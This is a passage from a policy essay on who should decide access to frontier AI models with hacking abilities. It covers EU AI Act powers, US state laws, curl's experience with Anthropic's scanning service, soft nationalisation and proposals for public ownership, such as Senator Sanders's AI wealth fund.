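The EU's AI Act gives public officials considerable access. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the company complies with the law or to investigate serious risks. The office can require access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw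 or recall a model. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the American review, which relies on a classified threshold.

These powers help regulators but don't give prospective users access to a model. An expert the Commission appoints can test a model for the Commission but can't use it to protect a hospital's network. The Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but none of the three articles lets it order a company to give a particular customer access.

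American state laws are mainly about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This is probably the closest any of these state laws comes to regulating access, though it gives outsiders no way to contest a refusal.

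New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will likewise require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a developer included its access rules in its safety framework, an auditor might check whether it followed them.

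None of the four laws appears to give an outsider a right to use a model or to learn why a developer refused access. A duty to give reasons wouldn't be very unusual, since American lenders already have to tell people why they turned them down for credit.

### When a developer refuses a small maintainer

A maintainer can get some of the benefit of a strong model without having access to it. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes signing a contract for Mythos through a Linux Foundation project and then waiting for weeks. Someone who already had access offered to scan curl and send a report. Stenberg accepted, and wrote that the difference between this and having access wasn't that important.

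In the autumn curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects and sends the maintainers its findings. The first email, on November 5, listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. For the last one, Anthropic's system recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. The reports were long, and although some included usable fixes, people usually had to write their own. Eleven of the bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote the post. He suggested that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so minor.

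A scan gave Stenberg much of what he wanted from access, but Anthropic still chose the model and the timing. A maintainer with direct access could decide which parts of the code to examine, and could test each repair before publishing it.

Now take a less famous project, with two volunteers looking after code that thousands of products use. They apply for a restricted model and the developer refuses. Under Anthropic's current rules they could keep using its public models and reapply after seven days. The proposals would give them quite different things:

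| Proposal | What the two volunteers would get |
|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists: published criteria | A standard to compare their work with, though only for models in the federal programme. Small size should not count against them if their code is important. |
| RUSI: shared access standards | Similar terms from every developer that adopted the standards, and perhaps temporary access limited to scanning their own code. |
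| Free Systems: independent body | A decision by people who don't work for the developer, if the body handled admissions. They could also complain to the FTC if a developer broke its public promises. |
| Scorah and Petras: a seat for watchdogs | Allies who could publicise the refusal but not reverse it. |
| Hassabis: standards body | No route to the restricted model, but some assurance about the safety of models on general sale. |
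| Stimson Center: wider distribution | More help with repairs, and open models that they could use without applying. |
| Manhattan Institute: scheduled open releases | A less capable model, later, which they could run without anyone's permission. |

The volunteers would probably gain most from written reasons for a rejection and a quick appeal to someone outside the company. RUSI asks what recourse a rejected applicant should have, but it doesn't design the procedure. The reviewer could need only the application and the published criteria, and could send a bad decision back to the company without choosing the users itself.

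### Delay, secrecy and industry influence

Developers worry that public oversight will delay their products. An early draft of the June order would have given the government 90 days to review a model, but the final version allows up to 30. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said that developers could now comply without delaying a release, because the review could run alongside their other preparations. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

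That dispute is about testing models. Rules on who gets access need not delay a release, because a developer can publish its criteria beforehand and keep taking applications afterwards. Private decisions can also be slow. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its middle tier within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays.

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that outside assessors would add some time and expense, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have the contracts, staff and secure buildings. RUSI concedes that standards bodies often work slowly, and suggests publishing basic criteria now and formal standards later. That seems sensible, though the basic criteria might stay in place longer than intended.

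Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. If the government published its hacking tests, attackers might learn from them. Developers could also train their models to do well on those tasks, which is why Hassabis wants some tests that developers haven't seen. But the government can keep a test secret and still publish what a water company must show to become a trusted partner.

Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Engadget before seeing the final order that an opaque procedure could let an administration block a model for political reasons and claim it was for security. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with the approval of drugs and vehicles. Regulators in those fields use some mix of published criteria, public comment and records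 that courts or journalists can later examine. The Federation's assessors would provide a partial check on the classified work, but the public would have to trust them.

The objection about industry influence is the hardest to answer. The June order gives companies significant influence over which models the government tests, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Hassabis, who runs one of the developers, proposes that developers pay for most of the standards body and advise on its first tests. The Free Systems essay warns that a badly designed Glasswing could become a cartel, with newcomers having to ask established companies for licences.

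The essay's historical examples are mixed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a new industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and safety improved markedly. The essay notes that nuclear power then stagnated for decades, but doesn't show that the institute caused this. It concludes that self-regulation is more credible when independent experts do the assessments, most of the industry takes part, companies that stay out face a serious disadvantage, and regulators, insurers or courts back up the decisions.

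The Federation's research centres avoid depending on developers' money, but they depend on the Department of Defense, which has had its own dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. RUSI worries more about governments capturing companies than about companies capturing governments. A developer that negotiates its terms alone has little power to refuse an official, particularly if the government has just labelled it a security risk, as it did Anthropic. It could refuse an improper request more easily if the rules were public and also applied to its rivals.

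## The case for national-security control without public ownership

Supporters of national-security control worry most about a developer that can refuse officials, while RUSI worries that a developer may be too weak to refuse them. The supporters argue that a model able to attack a power grid or a bank is a matter of national defence, and that the government should have the final say over it even if the developer stays privately owned.

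### Why the state might claim the final say

The argument starts from the state's duty to protect people from attack, which is why governments don't let companies keep their own nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that no chief executive should command such a system alone. Courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he writes, while AI labs' own governance arrangements collapsed at the first test. He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

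*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) adds nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography as historical precedents, and concludes that governments have always taken charge of the security uses of any technology that shifts the balance of power. Cryptography is a poor example, because it spread even though the US government classed encryption as a munition and demanded access to people's keys. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, counts it among the few cases in which modern states failed to lock a technology down. Leicht thinks AI will be easier to control because it depends on huge data centres, advanced chips and the government's goodwill.

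Officials may also know things that a developer can't. A company sees how its customers use a model, but it doesn't run intelligence operations in rival countries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list ways to find out how far other countries have got, including signals intelligence and tracking chips and data centres. They think governments are best placed to do much of this work. Aschenbrenner argues that if stealing a model's weights became the top priority of China's intelligence service, a company probably couldn't prevent it without help from American intelligence agencies. The company's researchers might have to accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and work in rooms built for handling secrets.

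Grogan is mainly concerned about a supplier's power to refuse. An electricity company can't cut off a weapons factory just because it disapproves of the weapons, and he thinks the same should apply to a model that defence contractors have built into their systems. If the developer changes its terms, that causes problems for all of those contractors. He applies this argument to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Grogan says governments and voters should decide whether to allow these uses, without saying that Anthropic was wrong about either.

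But a use may be lawful only because no legislature has considered it yet, so "any lawful use" can cover a great deal. The government also has other ways to avoid a veto. Grogan himself recommends open-weight models to governments, since no supplier can withdraw a model whose weights the government holds. The best open models trail the frontier by a few months, so the government would have to accept less capable models, but it wouldn't have to control any developer.

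Some developers are sympathetic to state control. In March Altman said it might be better if building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) "were a government project", but added that this didn't seem very likely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

### The rights that make up control

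The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats seizure as the far end of a long scale and focuses on who has custody of a model, who can release it, who controls access and who makes the final decision. A government can hold several of these rights without owning shares in the developer, although people usually take nationalisation to mean state ownership.

Custody means holding a model's weights. The rights to release the model, choose its users and set its permitted uses are separate, because different people can hold them. The right to profit must also be listed, because who holds it is the clearest sign of whether ownership has changed.

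| Right | Ordinary regulation | Soft nationalisation | Full nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the model | The company, under general security rules | The company, under state supervision; the state may also hold a copy | The state |
| Release | The company, once it meets published requirements | The company proposes a release, and officials can delay or stop it | The state |
| Choice of users | The company, within general laws such as sanctions | Officials can approve, exclude or give priority to particular users | The state |
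| Permitted uses | The company, within the law | Officials can forbid uses and insist on their own | The state |
| Profit | Shareholders, after tax | Mostly shareholders, after tax | The state, which also bears the losses |

Soft, or de facto, nationalisation is state control of a company's key decisions while the company stays privately owned. It is harder to distinguish from regulation than from full nationalisation. A drug regulator, for example, can keep a medicine off the market without nationalising the drug industry. The difference is mainly in how much discretion officials have. A regulator applies published rules to every company, and a company that meets them can go ahead. Under soft nationalisation, officials decide case by case, and a company may not know beforehand what will satisfy them.

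A government can also hold some of the rights without the others. It could demand a copy of the weights and let the developer choose its customers. Or it could hold a golden share, a small stake that carries a veto over specified decisions, which would let it block a release while taking almost none of the profit.

### From a single project to a set of levers

Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He wrote that the arrangement "doesn't need to look like literal nationalization", and compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Companies would return to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.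 He thought regulation was too slow when the situation might change every week.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the predictions in May 2026. Most of the technical ones he examined were holding up, but the political ones generally weren't. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to start such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so Aschenbrenner could still be right.

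Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in 2024 that a single national project was unlikely. Frontier AI had attracted more than a trillion dollars of private money, and several labs were part of companies too large and too closely integrated for the government to buy or break up easily. A takeover would also remove the competition that had put American developers ahead. They expected "soft nationalization" instead, in which the government would add controls as its security worries grew and take ownership only as a last resort.

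They listed thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to severe. For customers, the government might begin by asking developers to name their main clients. It could then require identity checks or advance approval of large contracts, or ban whole categories of foreign users. In the most severe step, a government agency would become the only distributor of advanced AI and decide who received the technology, much as the Energy Department has managed uranium. The mildest steps are ordinary regulation, but the last would take the choice of users away from the developer while leaving its shareholders in place.

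Events since June 2026 fit this account better than Aschenbrenner's, because officials have put pressure on separate companies and have not merged them.

### What the bill in Congress says

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would have the Energy Department develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill on September 29, 2025.

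The Cairo Review quotes the same words from a draft by another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn. Her draft came out almost six months after Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, and her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in their bill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that her draft would also direct the department to study nationalising AI labs. Blackburn appears to have taken the programme from the earlier bill, so Hawley and Blumenthal probably used the wording first.

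The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which the U.S. Congress had not passed by early February 2026, would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The bill wouldn't nationalise anything by itself, but it would let the government obtain a copy of every such model without buying a share in any company.

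The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects to the same demand in Blackburn's draft because a second copy gives spies a second target. The Energy Department helps maintain the American nuclear arsenal, but hackers broke into its systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of the country's nuclear weapons. This record weakens the claim that weights would be safer with the state. The government may well be better than a company at detecting foreign spies, but it could help companies detect them without taking the weights.

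### Three stages and four triggers

The Cairo Review describes how American control might grow in three stages:

1. **Visibility.** Developers report on their models, computing clusters and security incidents, and let officials test the models.
2. **Conditional permission.** Officials have a say in who may use a model, what they may do with it and whether its weights may leave the company.
3. **Operational integration.** Developers do classified work, depend on defence contracts, and give the government priority when computing capacity is short.

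Full nationalisation would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The Cairo Review thinks the labs are more likely to end up like weapons manufacturers, privately owned but dependent on the state. It also expects cloud companies to gain influence, since Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the suspected flaw in Fable 5 before the June suspension.

Four kinds of event could speed up the move to national-security control. A model might cross a widely recognised danger threshold, officials might learn of a major training run too late, the armed forces might come to depend on frontier models, or a rival such as China might make a breakthrough. These events would justify different responses. Missing a training run is a reason to improve reporting. Military dependence is a reason to guarantee the armed forces a supply, but it has little bearing on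 whether a bank or university should have the same model.

According to the paper, soft nationalisation is "already underway". One sign of the second stage is that the government helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier. But developers submit models for review voluntarily under the June order, so that stage is far from complete.

### Leicht on shaping what he can't stop

Leicht, writing in August 2026, also expects control to grow, and he doesn't much like it. He would accept more misuse of AI if that let more of the world benefit from the strongest models. But he thinks the security risks are real and that politicians will act on them, so he expects outright resistance to fail.

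In Leicht's account, the early phase has no clear legal basis. Officials let developers know they want to be involved, and developers agree for fear of something worse. In the middle phase, officials make open-weight models harder to sell and host, and use their early access to closed models to slow releases. They can delay a release without forbidding it by letting an evaluation drag on. Later, a president could combine export laws with the Defense Production Act to turn a private developer into something close to a government body. Leicht expects officials to overreach and then partly retreat each time, leaving some new restriction in place.

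Secrecy would make this hard to reverse. Once the evidence is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they are qualified to judge it, and outsiders have no way to check. Leicht wants to build up expertise outside these agencies. He proposes keeping civilian bodies such as CAISI involved, strengthening protection for whistleblowers, and having a body that can investigate accidents but not regulate. He also supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that provides for independent evaluators. If those evaluators tested models better than the National Security Agency did, the agency could no longer claim to be indispensable.

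This plan is practical, but Congress or the developers would have to guarantee evaluators early access too, because an evaluator can't outperform the agency on a model that only the agency has seen. Even then, evaluators couldn't replace secret intelligence about a foreign attack.

### How much control the argument supports

In principle, the state's duty to prevent attacks supports control only over dangerous uses of a model. Anthropic's June release showed how to separate these from other uses, since the public version of the model blocked hacking requests while approved defenders could make them. As long as such safeguards work, the state has no security reason to decide which law firm or school may use the public version.

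However, the safeguards may not work well enough. Leicht expects officials to ask whether someone will bypass them, distil the model or steal it from a poorly protected data centre. A company can usually answer only that this is unlikely or would take time, and he doubts that an intelligence official will accept that. If a safeguard can't reliably separate dangerous uses from harmless ones, the only way to stop the dangerous ones is to restrict the whole model. The case for wider control therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that safeguards fail, and it is strongest for open-weight models, because users can train the safeguards out.

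Secret intelligence is a good reason to consult officials, and perhaps to let them pause a release briefly while they explain the threat to company staff with security clearance. It doesn't show that officials should permanently choose who uses the model. The complaint about a supplier's veto justifies even less government control. It would support a guaranteed supply for lawful defence work, but the developer could still decide who else gets the model.

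Only Aschenbrenner's argument about command would justify control of nearly everything, including what a developer does with a model internally. If a system could give its owner military supremacy, blocking hacking requests from customers wouldn't help much, because the danger would come from the owner. The argument depends on AI becoming that powerful, and on a government being a safer owner than a company.

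Barnett and Scher doubt that national-security control would be safe enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development. They judge that, compared with light regulation, a US national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. The risk of losing control of the AI would stay high. These ratings are opinions, and a full national project goes well beyond soft control. But if the ratings are right, a government could keep models away from criminals and still make the world more dangerous.

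RUSI uses the term securitisation for when officials treat an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide it outside ordinary politics. It accepts that frontier models deserve some security attention, but objects that a preoccupation with them can distract from basic protections such as secure logins and resistance to phishing. This objection applies at every level of control, because a hospital with weak passwords remains easy to attack whoever controls the strongest model.

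### Whether "nationalisation" is too strong a word

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts subsidies, export controls, equity stakes and national-security vetoes as early forms of nationalisation, and concludes that AI nationalisation has already begun. That definition is too broad to be very useful. The United States restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China, but Nvidia's shareholders still own the company and its managers still run it. "Nationalisation" also suggests a lasting transfer, whereas the government lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days.

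Someone who uses the term can reply that an order may still influence developers after it ends. A developer that has had one model taken off the market may consult officials before releasing the next, even if no law requires it. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to their models. The important question is then whether a developer could refuse the next request without serious harm to its business.

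At the end of 2026, the US government has a partial say over the release of models with strong hacking abilities and over who uses them. Developers still hold the weights, write most of the terms of use and keep the revenue. "Soft nationalisation" is a reasonable name for where this could lead, but it overstates how far the government has gone.

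## The case for public ownership

People who favour public ownership want the public to receive at least some of a developer's profits, which national-security control would leave with shareholders. Most also want the public to have power over the company. Their proposals range from a takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic to a small, non-voting government stake.

### Taking over the companies

One case for public ownership rests on the developers' finances. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, his co-author on a book about AI and democracy, make it in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, a Guardian essay from the summer of 2026. They doubt that either company will ever make a lasting profit. A frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so a company has little time to recover the cost of training it. Prices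 stay low because the best models perform similarly and free open models are close behind. If investors lose faith, the companies will collapse even though many people rely on their products. Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take them over at that point.

Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The part that develops models would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress, which already oversees about $200 billion of research and development. The data centres that run the models would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict pricing rules. Schneier and Sanders expect public models to be more transparent, to take no money from advertisers and to train only on properly licensed data. A public programme could also avoid some of the duplicated training runs that competing companies pay for.

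This would probably widen access to ordinary models, but the essay doesn't discuss who should get a model as dangerous as Mythos Preview. Schneier and Sanders want the most important models to become "open", which would make such a model available to attackers too. If the public laboratory restricted it instead, somebody would still have to choose the users and hear appeals.

The collapse hasn't happened either. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion it first sought, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Potential buyers of Anthropic's shares have also lowered their estimates of the company's value, from $1.5 trillion to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion. Investors are more cautious, but far from rejecting either company.

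The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalise AI companies without waiting for a collapse. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column published by the news site Zeteo on October 30, 2026, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and still works there. Outsiders can't see into the labs, so they can't tell whether such forecasts are sincere or meant to raise the companies' value before they go public. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage.

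Some readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he blamed himself for the misunderstanding, because he hadn't known that France paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s. He would pay the owners nothing, though the Constitution may require compensation, and would use the Defense Production Act to force them to give up the companies. He calls this "a sovereignty question", meaning that the people should prevail over the companies' owners.

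Ackerman's argument is about power more than money. It resembles Aschenbrenner's view that no chief executive should command such a system, although their politics are very different. Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in what he calls the "Security State", which would own the developers if the present government seized them. His argument gives a good reason to take power from the companies, but someone who shares his distrust of the security agencies would want to know who would run the models afterwards.

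Socialists disagree about nationalising AI. Dustin Guastella, in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that the public built AI through its collective work, and that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that companies designed AI to make labour cheaper, and that a new owner wouldn't change this. A public owner could sell the same models to the same employers, especially if it needed the money.

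### Sharing profits and controlling access

Much of the American debate concerns partial ownership. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, gives two reasons for it. He wants the public to have a direct role in deciding AI's future, and he wants the wealth AI generates to improve everyone's life.

Redistributing the gains from AI and strengthening public oversight are easy to confuse as aims, because a full owner gets both the profits and the control. Wu (2026) treats them separately in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, a comparison of ownership mechanisms for the legal publication Lawfare, and asks which mechanisms serve each aim. A government can get either profits or control without the other. In June the US government got Anthropic to suspend two models without owning any of its shares. The government has owned almost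 a tenth of the chipmaker Intel since 2025, but the deal gave it no seat on Intel's board.

| Form of ownership | Who gets the profits | Say over who uses a model |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stake | The public gets a share | None |
| Voting stake | The public gets a share | Indirect, through the board, and only if the stake is large |
| Public wealth fund | The fund pays residents or finances public services | Depends on whether the fund's shares carry votes |
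| Public lab beside the private ones | The state keeps any income and pays the costs | Full control of its own models, none over private ones |
| Allied partnership | Governments and companies divide them by agreement | The partners decide together |
| Full takeover | The state, which also bears the losses | Full control |

Senator Sanders's main argument is that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, answers that every new technology builds on earlier work, and that influence doesn't create ownership. Even if Sanders is right, his argument justifies payment much better than control. A novelist whose books went into a model may deserve some money, but this gives her no special claim to decide which power companies should have a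 hacking tool. A fund that paid only Americans would also leave out the many people outside the United States who wrote training data.

### The Intel stake and OpenAI's offer

The Intel stake is the main American precedent for passive ownership. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion of this came from grants that the government had awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme called Secure Enclave. Days before the deal was announced, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

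The investment has done well so far. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, the shares were worth $61 billion at their peak and about $41 billion after a fall in the autumn. A public service that depended on selling those shares would have lost a third of its money within weeks. By late October, the government had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to acquire them, and nobody has overall responsibility for managing these investments.

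Trump wants to extend the idea to AI. He has called government stakes in the largest AI companies "a beautiful thing" that would make Americans partners in the AI revolution (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). In November he said he would have loved a stake in Nvidia but didn't want to be sued, and that it was "probably not too late". His advisers differ on where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use them to start savings accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that invests on the public's behalf.

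Sam Altman reportedly suggested in early talks with the administration that OpenAI and other leading developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, could each give a 5% stake to a government-run fund. It was unclear whether the other developers would agree. Altman argued that a financial interest in OpenAI was the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI.

There may be other motives. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, suspect that AI billionaires expect to get back more in favourable policies than they give up in shares. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, says developers have begun to talk about government intervention because they want to pass on their legal liabilities, such as those for copyright infringement. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) quotes him predicting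 that many of his clients will sue the developers unless they are nationalised first. Karp sells software to governments and is hardly neutral, but a developer threatened by a court or regulator could plausibly gain from having the government as a part-owner.

Kalash wants a public stake that wouldn't offer this protection. A separate public fund would hold the shares, so that no ministry could both own part of an AI company and regulate it or buy from it. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended, and it would either have no board seats or fill them with independent trustees whose task is purely financial. Companies would get no exemption from competition or liability law, no preference in government contracts and no automatic rescue. Omarova (2026), who compares Norway's wealth fund, Germany's development bank and Singapore's state holding company, likewise treats the design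 of such institutions as central to their success.

Kalash would also ask for more than money from companies that benefit from public computing power, energy or research grants. In return, they might have to provide cheap computing to start-ups and universities, and give researchers access for work in the public interest. These terms would do more for access than the shares would, but they would be set by a contract that the government could negotiate without owning any shares.

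### What 5% of OpenAI would be worth

At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. Split equally among the roughly 340 million US residents, that would be about $184 each, compared with about $125 at the March valuation of $852 billion.

The $184 per resident is a one-time amount, which a fund could pay out only by selling its entire holding. If the fund instead paid out 5% of its value each year, the rate in Senator Sanders's bill, each resident would get about $9 annually. Adding a similar stake in Anthropic would roughly double these amounts. The amounts are uncertain because the valuation comes from a round in which investors had bought only about $11 billion of shares. A fund that tried to sell $62.5 billion of them might get a much lower price.

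A non-voting 5% stake in OpenAI would not give the public a say over who uses its models. Shareholders with votes elect a company's directors, the directors appoint its managers, and the managers decide who gets a model and on what terms. Non-voting shareholders can't take part in electing the directors. Even if the shares did carry votes, 5% would rarely be enough to choose a director, and shareholders don't normally vote on individual customers. OpenAI could still refuse access to a hospital whose patients each owned a small part of the company.

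### Senator Sanders's voting stake

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, pursues both aims. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, including data centres, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Each company would pay a one-time tax in shares that would give the public fund half ownership. A company with other large businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business.

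The company would pay the tax by issuing new shares. For the fund to own a fraction f of a company with N shares, the company must issue N × f/(1 − f) new ones. For a 50% stake, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, leaving its existing owners with half the company. For a 5% stake, it would issue only about five. The fund would also receive half of each class of share, so founders couldn't keep control by holding a special class with extra votes.

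An independent commission of seven people would vote the fund's shares and choose its directors in each company. The president would appoint the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do so even when it hurt the company's profits. The commission would have to publish its votes at least every three months.

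The fund's voting power would be more useful for stopping a release than for widening access. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority but couldn't pass one alone. Its directors could probably stop a company from selling a dangerous model, but they would need some of the other directors to agree before they could force the company to give a particular hospital or software maintainer access. Their goals include fair competition among AI companies, but not fair access for users. The bill also forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate rivals' competitive conduct, which might make it harder to set one access policy for all of them.

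Sanders's plan promises much more money than OpenAI's. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The estimate used June valuations, from before AI shares fell. Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10%, as TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* points out.

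Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, so Congress may be more receptive in 2027. But the senator would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it.

### A public lab or an allied project

In their June essay, Sanders and Schneier argue that shares are a poor way to achieve either of the senator's aims. They would instead distribute the profits through taxes, perhaps on data centres' energy use, and influence the technology through what they call an AI public option. Public institutions would build and run their own models, and private companies would have to match them to win customers.

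Switzerland already has a public model, Apertus, which public servants and university researchers built on existing public supercomputers using appropriately licensed data. Sanders and Schneier admit that it can't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far above them for transparency. Spain and Singapore also run public AI labs. In Italy, the Five Star Movement has called for state-run AI to protect public institutions from the influence of large technology companies. Il Foglio objects that the party is confusing state ownership with keeping data under Italian control, which a private Italian company could also do.

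A public lab could choose its own users and publish its reasons without seizing anything. But it would help someone shut out of a restricted model only if its model were nearly as good. Apertus may be good enough for a school, but probably not for a water company looking for flaws that the strongest models can find. If a public lab caught up, it would have to decide for itself whether its model was too dangerous to release.

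In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together. He expects training to become so expensive that only the richest companies and states can afford it. By 2030 a single training run might use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and need a data centre with the power demand of a city of a million people. A joint project could do this work at a few heavily protected sites. Belfield thinks it could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project led by one government or by large technology companies.

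The partners would begin with a pilot project and increase their investment if it went well. They would then bring in the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Members would gain access to the advanced chips needed for training. An international agency would monitor each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules couldn't import those chips.

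An international partnership is the only one of these forms of public ownership that would give other governments a share in the decisions, which might have spared ENISA its long wait for Mythos. The partners would still have to decide how to resolve disputes over a user's access, and a project led by the United States might just follow American wishes. Belfield assumes that more computing will keep producing better models. If cheaper methods worked as well, companies and countries outside the partnership could build frontier models, and its members would lose control over access.

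### The purchase price

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at current valuations would cost about $2.5 trillion, more than twelve times the research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite. To avoid this cost, Schneier and Sanders would wait for a collapse, Ackerman would refuse to pay, and Senator Sanders would collect a tax in shares.

None of these solutions covers the cost of keeping up afterwards. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March alone, and a government that owned the whole company would have to find such sums itself or train fewer models. Schneier and Sanders would welcome less training. But they propose to take over only two companies. If those two trained fewer models, Google, Meta and others could move ahead, and private executives would again decide who could use the strongest models.

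Senator Sanders's bill would leave private investors in place but make raising money more expensive for them. Whenever a company sold ten shares to a new investor, it would have to give the fund another ten for free, so existing private owners would give up nearly twice as much of their ownership to raise the same amount. The bill also bars the fund from rescuing a failing company, which protects taxpayers but rules out using the fund for the kind of takeover that Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want.

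### Loss of staff

Many people who can train a frontier model earn far more than civil servants. Schneier and Sanders would put them on civil-service pay and let anyone who objected leave. They hope others would stay for the mission, since both companies say they exist to develop AI safely for humanity's benefit. They also point to America's long record of public research in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power.

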